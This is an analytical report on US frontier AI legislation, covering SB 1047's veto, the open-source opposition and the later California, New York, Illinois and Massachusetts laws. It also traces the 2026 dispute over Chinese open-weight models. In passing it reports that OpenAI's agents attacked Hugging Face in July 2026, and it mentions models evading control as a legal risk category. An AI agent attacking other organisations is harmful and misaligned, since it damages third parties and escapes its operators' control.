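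The firm's broader worry about scope was more reasonable. It cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations would pass 10²⁶ in about ten months, so Meta could expect the law to cover its open models soon.

### What the August concessions bought

Wiener made his largest concessions on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have overseen developers. They removed the requirement that developers certify their safety work under penalty of perjury, which had led critics to warn that startup founders would go to jail. They also ruled out civil penalties for violations that caused no harm or imminent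 threat.

The main concession to open source was the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which no agency could change. It would have had little effect at first, because the bill also set a computing threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning. Reaching that threshold would have cost about $30 million, if 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million. The minimum would have mattered later, when computing became cheaper or if regulators lowered the threshold.

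A week earlier, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had sent their joint letter to Wiener, members of the Assembly and the governor's office. They praised CalCompute, the bill's plan for a public computing cluster for academics and startups, but thought the bill needed significant structural changes. They didn't mention the shutdown duty, which suggests the June rewrite had dealt with it. Their other requests can be used to judge how far Wiener went to meet them.

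| What the letter asked for | What the final bill contained |
|---|---|
| A clearer meaning for "reasonable assurance" that a model is safe | A duty of "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard, with a list of factors for judging it |
| Relief from naming tests that would be sufficient to assure safety, especially for derivatives | A duty to record the tests carried out before release |
| Legal requirements for how a regulator updates the thresholds | Annual updates by an existing state agency, with some criteria |
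| A broader definition of open-source AI | No definition of open-source AI |

Wiener met many of these requests, but Mozilla still opposed the bill. In a statement issued as the bill went to Newsom, Mozilla welcomed "many of the positive changes" but asked him to pursue alternatives. It criticised only one specific provision, which let the Board of Frontier Models oversee the thresholds without any legal requirement to update them as AI proved safe. This complaint was overstated, because the bill required yearly updates reflecting technological developments and the scientific literature, although it didn't explicitly require officials to raise the thresholds when models proved harmless.

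Mozilla issued that statement alone, so it isn't evidence that EleutherAI and Hugging Face also stayed opposed. Some critics thought much less of the August changes than Mozilla did. A writer at From the New World, a blog hostile to the AI safety movement, called them "basic and insufficient" and claimed that Wiener had merely renamed the Frontier Model Division as the Board of Frontier Models, but the June version had contained both.

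Anthropic was the clearest convert. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that it had promised to support the bill if legislators made several changes, including removing the Frontier Model Division. By the time of the veto, it was cautiously in favour. So the August concessions won over a company that sells closed models but only softened the tone of the best-documented open-source critic.

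### Opponents with money at stake, and opponents without

All 21 opponents on the committee's June list of registered positions were companies or business groups. Some had little to do with AI, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. The list omits R Street and the AI Alliance, but it shows that organised business opposed the bill early.

Surprisingly, the list also shows two civil-liberties groups, EFF and Oakland Privacy, registered as "support if amended". It doesn't give their conditions, but neither group was an opponent at that point.

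Financial interests are easy to identify for some opponents and hard to separate from professional ones for others.

| Stake | Opponents | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| They build AI, sell it or invest in it | Meta, Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and over 130 startup founders | Liability and compliance costs would slow the industry and deter open releases |
| They combine public-interest or academic work with commercial ties | Fei-Fei Li, Ion Stoica, Mozilla, Hugging Face, the AI Alliance | Developers would stop publishing the models that researchers and startups depend on |
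| They have no obvious direct stake | EleutherAI, many of the academics who signed a letter against the bill, R Street | Research would suffer, and developers would answer for things they can't control |

Meta had the most to lose from restrictions on open release. People had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times, and it warned legislators that the bill would discourage open releases. Andreessen Horowitz disclosed in its letter that it had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers.

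Li, a Stanford professor often called the "godmother of AI", was probably the most influential academic opponent. She warned that the bill would "cripple public sector and academic AI research". Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that she had also founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. He says she wrongly claimed the bill's "kill switch" would effectively destroy the open-source community.

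Ion Stoica, who teaches at Berkeley and co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and Chinese companies became the leading publishers of open models anyway. This shows that the American lead was fragile even without the bill, though it doesn't prove him wrong about the bill's effects.

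Dozens of other academics signed a letter arguing that the bill would interfere with their academic freedom and hamper research, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill shortly before the August concessions. They argued that developers can't completely control what people do with their products. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Alexander speculates about her investments and a political rivalry with Wiener, but offers no proof that either affected her decision.

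Wiener had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and spent months collecting comments, but the strength of the reaction still surprised him. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he said, according to *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* in the libertarian magazine Reason. The article presents the remark as a response to the backlash from academics and industry. The quotation is too short to show whether he meant the dispute over open source or the wider one over AI safety.

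Reason itself criticized the safety movement for depending on rich donors and wanting to pause AI research, but didn't accuse it of wanting to stop every open frontier release. The movement's hard-line reputation may therefore have reduced libertarian support for the bill, but the article contains no evidence that a hard line on open weights was the cause.

### An unusual group of supporters

The bill's supporters were just as varied. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed it, so politicians could find eminent academics on either side. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, also supported it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) describes his support, like Anthropic's, as cautious. Alexander valued Musk's endorsement because opponents were presenting the bill as an attack on progress by Democrats who liked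 regulation, and Musk didn't fit that description.

Supporters also hoped that opposition from Google, Meta and OpenAI would end the accusation of regulatory capture, since a law designed to protect those companies should have appealed to them. Alexander doesn't think any opponent changed their mind or even stopped making the claim. If he is right, a bill's supporters can't win back allies lost to a false rumour just by denying it.

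The youth organisation Encode Justice and the progressive group Economic Security Project Action sponsored the bill alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Economic Security Project Action contributed the idea for CalCompute, which was partly a benefit for academics. The Service Employees International Union's California branch and the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill.

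Some of this support had little to do with catastrophic risk. The writer Dean Ball, whom Alexander quotes, thought that many of the actors simply disliked AI, and that some dismissed the danger the bill was meant to prevent. Their support still helped the sponsors. A bill that loses open-source developers can gain unions, so any estimate of its lost allies has to account for new ones.

### The votes and the veto

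The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly followed by 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The Senate then approved the amended version by 29 to 9, according to the office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Kris Yotam's wiki page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists slightly different counts of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. The roll call on FastDemocracy's page of the same title also lists 48 Assembly members in favour.

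The bill passed comfortably on any of these counts, but the number of senators against it grew from one to nine while its penalties were shrinking. Either the concessions didn't attract votes, or the campaign against the bill grew too fast for them to offset. The Assembly majority was also about five votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

Newsom doesn't mention open source, open weights or researchers' access to models in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of their risks. Smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill didn't account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

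Newsom accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe to regulate, and he didn't rule out a California-only law.

Supporters didn't believe Newsom's explanation for his veto. Alexander pointed out that nobody had opposed the bill for being too lenient on small models. Opponents had feared it would reach small developers, and the sponsors had written the thresholds to reassure them. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz answered the veto message almost line by line. He thought the safeguards described in the message mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

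The AI Alliance, the Chamber of Commerce and the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng had all argued for regulating applications instead of models, and Newsom's preference for judging AI by its use resembles that argument. Open-source advocates may have influenced him through it, though he didn't name them. But trade associations with no particular interest in open models were also making the argument, so the resemblance can't show who persuaded him.

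### Lost allies, lobbying or a weak message?

Nate Soares thinks the bill was too mild to make politicians understand the danger, and the veto message partly supports him. In it, Newsom wrote about deepfakes, privacy and critical decisions, but not extinction or a loss of human control over AI. The bill's own findings didn't mention extinction either.

But legislators had heard the stronger warning. The first page of the committee's analysis quotes AI company employees on the possibility of human extinction, and the Assembly later passed the bill by a large margin. Newsom also accepted the need to act before a catastrophe. A blunter bill might have convinced him that the danger was greater, but he had said in May that California could put itself in a "perilous position" if it overregulated, so a stricter law seems unlikely to have worried him less.

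The loss of allies probably contributed to the veto. Lofgren's group and Pelosi both cited Li's article against the bill, so the argument about open source reached senior Democrats with the authority of a Stanford professor. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of AI advisers that included Li. Without opponents like her, he would have had more trouble presenting the veto as a defence of good science.

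SB 1047's sponsors lost Mozilla, the AI Alliance, R Street and Andreessen Horowitz over specific clauses. Each objected to some mixture of liability, thresholds, shutdown requirements and responsibility for other people's models. None gave the safety movement's opposition to all open frontier releases as a reason. Richard Ngo thought the bill helped push libertarians towards the accelerationists. That could be true, but the four groups' letters suggest that the text of the bill angered them. A bill that banned open frontier models would presumably have angered them more.

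The early shutdown clause was a damaging mistake. Legislators had largely fixed it by the end of June, but opponents were still attacking a "kill switch" in August. An organisation that has publicly condemned a bill has little reason to read every new version and announce it has changed its mind. The sponsors might have kept more open-source support if the clause in the first draft had covered only copies under the developer's control.

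Lobbying is the explanation that best fits the outcome. The bill passed the 120-member legislature by large majorities, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A few well-connected opponents could have the most influence when the decision rested with one official. The investor Ron Conway, a close ally of Newsom, reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. He had given $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021. Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, two other prominent Silicon Valley figures, also opposed the bill.

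The evidence for their influence is weak, though. Alexander relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, who had reason to prefer this explanation to blaming their own drafting. Nobody has shown that Conway changed Newsom's mind, and the governor's remarks in May suggest he may not have needed much persuading.

Industry would probably have fought the bill even if every open-source critic had stayed neutral. Google and OpenAI objected to it despite selling closed models, and investors had their own objections to the liability rules. Open-source support might have made a veto more embarrassing, but it probably wouldn't have prevented one.

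After the veto, Ball suggested splitting the bill into smaller ones, covering subjects such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency. His proposal offers a way to test why the bill lost allies. If open-source groups opposed it because of its clauses on liability and responsibility for derivative models, some of them should have been willing to support a later bill without those clauses.

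## Frontier AI laws since SB 1047: opposition and dilution compared

Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier AI bill by Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed Wiener's SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about three months later, Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, and Massachusetts legislators debated two versions of a similar bill that summer. None of these measures, in its latest form, has the clauses that upset open-source developers most in 2024, such as the shutdown duty and the responsibility for other people's derivative models. If those clauses drove potential allies away from SB 1047, some of those allies should have supported the later bills.

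### California's second attempt

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but requires much less of developers above it. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

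A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists some duties that apply to all developers above the computing threshold, regardless of revenue. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and they can't punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

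SB 53 has no separate rule for open weights. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying, so publishing the weights triggers the same report as selling access to a closed model. Developers don't have to guarantee how others will use the copies. The definition of a frontier developer seems to require that the developer itself use the full 10²⁶ operations, which would exclude a startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's model.

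Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The maximum penalty is now less than one day's revenue for a company at the threshold. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving even the cheapest covered model could have cost about $10 million.

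Most of these cuts had little to do with open weights. An audit is no harder for a company that publishes its models than for one that doesn't, and a smaller penalty helps both, so not all of the dilution was a concession to open-source developers. The cut that most directly affects open models is the loss of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was probably the bill's most valuable clause for people who fear open releases.

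Newsom's signing of SB 53 also casts doubt on his stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, that rules based on cost and computing power might miss small, dangerous models. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and exempts low-revenue developers from most of its duties, although his own working group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that warning in a joint letter, citing DeepSeek as an example. Training DeepSeek-V3 took only about a thirtieth of the threshold's computing power, so SB 53 wouldn't have covered it regardless of the company's revenue. The lighter duties in SB 53 explain Newsom's change of mind better than improved targeting does.

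### Most of the critics went quiet

The Assembly committee recorded nine organisations, all business groups, as opposing SB 53 either outright or unless amended. It had recorded 21 opponents of SB 1047 in June 2024. Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and R Street are not listed as supporters or opponents of SB 53.

That doesn't prove they had no objection, since R Street was also missing from the committee's list for SB 1047. R Street almost certainly hadn't changed its position, because one of its scholars, Adam Thierer, had argued since 2024 for a moratorium on state AI laws. A moratorium would have blocked SB 53 regardless of how the bill treated open models.

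Mozilla stayed silent on SB 53 rather than supporting it, even though the bill addressed the one specific complaint in Mozilla's final statement on SB 1047, about a state board's power over the thresholds. Under SB 53, only the legislature can change them. The California Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations after consulting academics and the open-source community. Mozilla's silence still helped Wiener, the bill's sponsor, because it meant that nobody of Mozilla's standing was giving the governor a reason to veto.

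The clearest change among the academics was Fei-Fei Li's move from SB 1047's most influential academic critic to a designer of SB 53, though she isn't on the newer bill's list of supporters. After the veto, Newsom chose her as one of three leaders of the working group whose report SB 53 is meant to put into law. The report recommended judging models by their marginal risk, and SB 53 excludes harm from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere.

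The University of California did register its support for SB 53. It has a stake in the bill, which revives the public computing cluster CalCompute and calls for the state to house it at the university if possible.

| Group | Position on SB 1047 | Position on later measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Opposed the final bill | On neither list for SB 53 |
| Hugging Face and EleutherAI | Asked for major changes | On neither list for SB 53 |
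| R Street | Opposed | On neither list for SB 53, but its scholar Thierer wanted a moratorium on state laws |
| Fei-Fei Li | Opposed | Co-led the group whose report SB 53 follows |
| Other academics | Dozens signed a letter against it | The University of California backed SB 53, while some institutions paid for ads against the RAISE Act |
| Oakland Privacy | Would support it if amended | Supported SB 53 |
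| EFF | Would support it if amended | On neither list for SB 53 |
| Anthropic | Cautiously in favour after amendments | Supported SB 53, SB 315 and the stronger Massachusetts bill |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Supported SB 315 but not the stronger Massachusetts bill |

The business groups still raised open source in their letter, asking legislators to make clear that a developer's duties don't extend to models that unaffiliated people have substantially modified. This was a fair concern about incident reports, because the text doesn't spell out whether the original developer has to report an incident if it learns that a criminal stripped the safeguards from a downloaded model and killed someone with it. But a duty to file a report is much less burdensome than SB 1047's potential liability for reckless release, and few open-source developers would fight a bill over it.

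### New York's act shrank without an open-source revolt

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, was tougher than SB 53 in several ways. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and extended whistleblower protection to contractors as well as employees. Penalties for violating its transparency requirements could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the California committee's comparison of the two bills.

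Governor Kathy Hochul signed a different version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) groups the amended act with SB 53 under a common template. New York had also considered an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Tokmakov (2026), citing Politico, reports in *The State AI Law War* that OpenAI was among the companies that pressed Hochul to match California instead of exceeding it.

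Some universities helped to weaken the act. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* describes an ad campaign against it by technology companies and academic institutions in the weeks before Hochul signed it. The campaign cost only about $17,000 to $25,000 but may have reached over two million people. A campaign this cheap probably didn't decide the outcome by itself, but it shows that some academic institutions were still willing to oppose a frontier safety law after SB 1047.

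New York is the best case for the view that compromise merely weakens laws, but the company best documented as asking for changes there was OpenAI, which sells closed models and wanted uniform rules across states. A sponsor would have faced OpenAI's lobbying even after giving open-source developers everything they asked for, and holding firm on open weights would have added Mozilla's opposition.

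### Illinois puts the audits back

SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same basic definitions and thresholds as the California and New York laws. Developers with over $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks, and all covered developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

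The law requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins (2026) says has no equivalent in California or New York. The audits start in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected that there were no certified auditors and no agreed standards for them to apply. The NYU Stern Center thinks the delay leaves time to develop both.

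Few legislators voted against the Illinois bill even though it brought back audits. The Senate passed it by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. SB 1047 also required audits, and 15 members of the California Assembly voted against it. The comparison is imperfect because Illinois has fewer AI companies than California, but a bill can evidently require audits without provoking the reaction that SB 1047 did.

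Particle News mentions that trade groups warned about effects on open-source work, along with liability and standards. This is limited evidence, and it names no open-source organisation. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, makes the related point that rules for the biggest models also affect the startups that build on them.

The auditors check only whether a developer has kept its own published promises, not whether its models are safe or its safeguards adequate, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The NYU Stern Center complains that some developers write in their frameworks only that they "may" seek outside advice, which nobody can meaningfully audit. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked only compliance, but with a much stricter set of rules.

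Less than ten months after California passed a law without audits, Illinois used it as a template and restored the audits, with the support of two leading AI companies. This disproves the claim that accommodation only ever weakens laws. But Illinois didn't restore SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases or anything close to its penalties. Someone whose main worry is open models could reasonably say that audits are easier to restore than the ban or the penalties.

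### Two versions of the Massachusetts bill

In Massachusetts, the requirements in a large economic development bill got weaker and then much stronger within a month. On 1 July 2026 the text included annual compliance audits. CCIA and SIIA (2026), two technology trade associations, opposed the audits in a letter and asked the state to study whether qualified auditors existed before requiring anyone to hire one. The letter doesn't mention open weights.

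The Massachusetts Senate's next draft did roughly what they wanted. The Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* describes safety frameworks, lawsuits by the attorney general, and a commission that would consider whether to require third-party audits. On 23 July the Senate passed the bill with a much tougher amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

The amendment restored the annual audits and added independent evaluations at least once every 120 days. The evaluator would assess how dangerous a large developer's models were, given the developer's safeguards, and whether the models could automate AI research. It would also say whether it disagreed with the developer's own risk report. Its only financial tie to the developer could be a market-rate fee that didn't depend on the result. It would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and would publish its findings.

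Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI had endorsed a milder version, which, according to Axios, had no regular independent testing and gave the attorney general no power to sue. That version may not have been the Senate's earlier draft, which allowed lawsuits.

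Donnie Fowler, who runs state policy at OpenAI, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. It isn't obvious why they would, because the amendment sets a schedule for evaluations but doesn't make developers wait for a result before releasing a model. The state also couldn't use the findings to halt development.

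The schedule suits closed models better than open ones. If a company publishes a model's weights the day after an evaluation ends, the next evaluation might not finish for 120 days, and the evaluator has another 30 days after delivering its report to publish it. The public could wait five months for an independent opinion on a model that nobody can withdraw. A sponsor could fix much of this by requiring the evaluation before any open release, without giving the evaluator a veto. Mozilla and EleutherAI might accept that, though no state has tried it.

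By late August, the Senate's version still needed agreement from the House and Governor Maura Healey, who was trying to attract AI companies to the state and hadn't proposed any such safeguards herself. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported in September that safety groups and Anthropic supported the language, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. The argument was mostly among companies that sell closed models and concerned how closely outsiders should inspect them.

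### The measures side by side

| Measure | Developers with the main duties | Outside checks | Maximum penalty | Treatment of open weights | AI companies' positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Annual audit | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Tests must allow for modified copies, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Anthropic cautiously for; Meta, Google and OpenAI against |
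| SB 53, California, 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | None required | $1 million | Same reports as closed models | Anthropic for |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar to California after the rewrite | None required | $10 million, then $30 million, before the rewrite | No separate rule in the shared template | OpenAI sought changes |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Similar to California | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No separate rule in the shared template | Anthropic and OpenAI for |
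| Massachusetts, earlier Senate draft | Large frontier developers | A commission to study audits | The attorney general could sue | No special rule announced | OpenAI backed this or a similar text |
| Massachusetts, as the Senate passed it | Large frontier developers | Annual audit, and an evaluation every 120 days | The attorney general could sue | No special rule in the amendment | Anthropic for; OpenAI and Google against |

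Since SB 1047, bill sponsors have gradually regained outside checks but not the power to stop a release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which could also serve as a template for a federal bill. Whether this helps safety advocates depends on how that template changes.

Tokmakov describes two strategies. Anthropic wants each state to go further than the last, while OpenAI wants states to copy one another until they have created a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". A weak first law is a step towards stronger ones under Anthropic's strategy but becomes the limit under OpenAI's. Both companies supported SB 315, but they disagreed over Massachusetts. Advocates who accepted SB 53 as a start were betting that later states would go further, and what Massachusetts does will be strong evidence of whether they were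 right.

### The 99–1 vote against a moratorium

Congress nearly blocked most of these laws before they passed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz championed a version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

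The people who defeated the moratorium had little else in common. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect musicians from AI imitation and children from online harm, led the effort with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had objected to the moratorium. Child-safety groups, AI safety groups and populists such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon also opposed it.

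Open weights played no visible part in the argument. The moratorium would have shielded open and closed models alike, so supporters of open models and people who wanted to ban them could both oppose it. These allies only had to agree that states should be free to pass laws, not on which laws to pass.

The vote gives some support to those who oppose compromise. A few days earlier, Blackburn had agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium with exemptions for child safety and artists. She abandoned the deal after critics pointed out that the exemptions wouldn't protect laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Those who refused the milder moratorium got a much better result than the deal would have given them. But they were trying to remove a clause, and coalitions that can block a measure often can't agree on what to pass instead.

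The margin also exaggerates how strongly senators felt, since Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in late 2025 that the "tech right", the technology investors and officials close to the Trump administration, hadn't fought hard for the moratorium because they expected to lose once the public was paying attention. He also doubted that populists would be reliable partners on frontier safety, because they cared mainly about jobs and children and supported safety proposals only incidentally. The 99 votes are therefore poor evidence of how many senators would back a strict frontier law, with or without a clause on open weights.

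### What else changed after 2024

The big laboratories changed their positions for reasons that had little to do with open-source clauses. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic praised the bill for dropping the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said it would formalise what Anthropic and others already did. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later endorsed SB 315 in Illinois. In April 2026, a few weeks before that endorsement, OpenAI was backing a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, according to Fortune (2026). SB 3444 would have shielded frontier developers from liability even if their AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. OpenAI's support for SB 315 therefore looks more like a preference for a predictable standard than new support for strict regulation.

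The governors differed as well. Only Newsom decided on both a bill with the clauses that had alarmed open-source developers and one without them, so California is the fairest comparison. Even that comparison is imperfect, because he had commissioned the report behind SB 53 and vetoing his own experts' ideas would have been awkward. Pritzker was more willing to regulate from the start. At the signing he accused Congress and the president of failing to act because many of them were "captive to special interests", as quoted in WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

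AI incidents may have helped the Massachusetts bill. PYMNTS connects interest in the bill to concern about rogue agents after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Massachusetts Senate voted later that month. But Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 in May, so that attack can't explain their votes.

Donors funded opposition to these laws throughout this period. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), had $100 million, much of it from Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

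Leicht compares Leading the Future with Fairshake, a super PAC that frightened politicians into supporting the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake succeeded partly because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians risked almost nothing by giving in. He expects the same method to work less well on AI, which voters do care about, and thinks a candidate can even gain by being seen as Big Tech's enemy. The margins in Illinois fit his view and suggest that a sponsor doesn't need to win over these donors. Removing a clause about open weights from a state bill wouldn't meet their objection anyway, because Leading the Future wanted a single national framework in place of state laws.

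## The July 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models and Anthropic's middle position

Open weights barely came up when state legislators replaced SB 1047 with milder laws, but they dominated American AI politics for about two weeks in July 2026. The dispute began with officials worried about China, not with safety advocates, so it gives some idea of the opposition a ban would meet no matter who proposed it.

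### From Kimi K3 to 235 signatures

In April Representative Bill Huizenga proposed sanctions on Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models through distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. By early July legislators were also considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese models. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought a ban on freely available files might violate the First Amendment, while Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought the administration might worry about hurting startups. Both considered rules on government purchases more workable.

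Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. According to Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Axios reported on 20 July that parts of the Trump administration were again trying to impose de facto bans on foreign open models. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation, which he called theft.

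The White House alleged that week that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5, The Indian Express reported. Moonshot denied it, according to TechRadar. The dates give some reason to doubt the allegation. The Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 on 12 June, days after its release, and access returned on 1 July. Moonshot had about three weeks at most to query the model before launching its own. Masnick writes that several people he consulted couldn't see how distillation was possible in that time. Moonshot could have copied older Claude models, but the White House's allegation was about Fable 5.

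On 22 July the Little Tech Association, representing more than 200 startups, wrote to the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary to oppose a ban. Its director, Harry Godfrey, argued that a ban would push all demand towards a few closed companies and raise prices (quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley*).

The more famous letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed on 24 July, and Microsoft, Meta and 22 others also signed it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that these three would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend. IT-Online printed a list of 77 names, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave the total as 235 on 2 August, which later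 passed 250.

### What the letter asks for and what it concedes

The signatories' case is mostly economic. They argue that startups, hospitals and universities could build on a strong model without training one or paying the prices charged for frontier models. Competition would lower costs across chips, cloud services and applications, and customers with their own copy of a model wouldn't be locked in to one supplier.

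They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue, as the Linux Foundation does, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the case against banning Chinese models. The defenders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that a ban would have taken away.

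The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. Mowshowitz objects on thezvi that it works for code, which many people can read and correct, but mostly not for weights. The patriotic framing also had a problem, because Xi Jinping was making much the same case for openness from Beijing (Fortune, 2026).

The signatories want the government to pay for computing power, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defend distillation as a normal technique and would deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures. Their letter doesn't mention China or any safety bill, and they take no position on whether developers should have to test a model before releasing it.

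That omission makes the letter weak evidence about laws that apply the same tests to open and closed models. The signatories ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which sounds like opposition to any rule meant to prevent a first catastrophe. But OpenAI signed the letter, and within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in Congress that he was open to mandatory testing before deployment, as long as it was the right version.

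### Who gains from open models

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position. The signatories mostly fit this pattern.

| Signatories | What they gain from open models |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Dell | More models mean more demand for chips and servers |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon | They rent out the computing power that customers need to run open models |
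| Meta, Mistral, Reflection AI | They publish models of their own |
| DoorDash, Replit | They use cheap open models, including Chinese ones |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | The startups they fund get cheaper AI |
| OpenAI | Little directly, since it mainly sells closed models, though it has published some open ones |
| Mozilla, the Linux Foundation | Their missions depend on openness, and both have commercial ties to AI companies |

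OpenAI was an unlikely signatory, and Mowshowitz thinks its signature shows how little the letter committed anyone to. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models despite signing. If so, signing was an easy way for OpenAI to avoid criticism.

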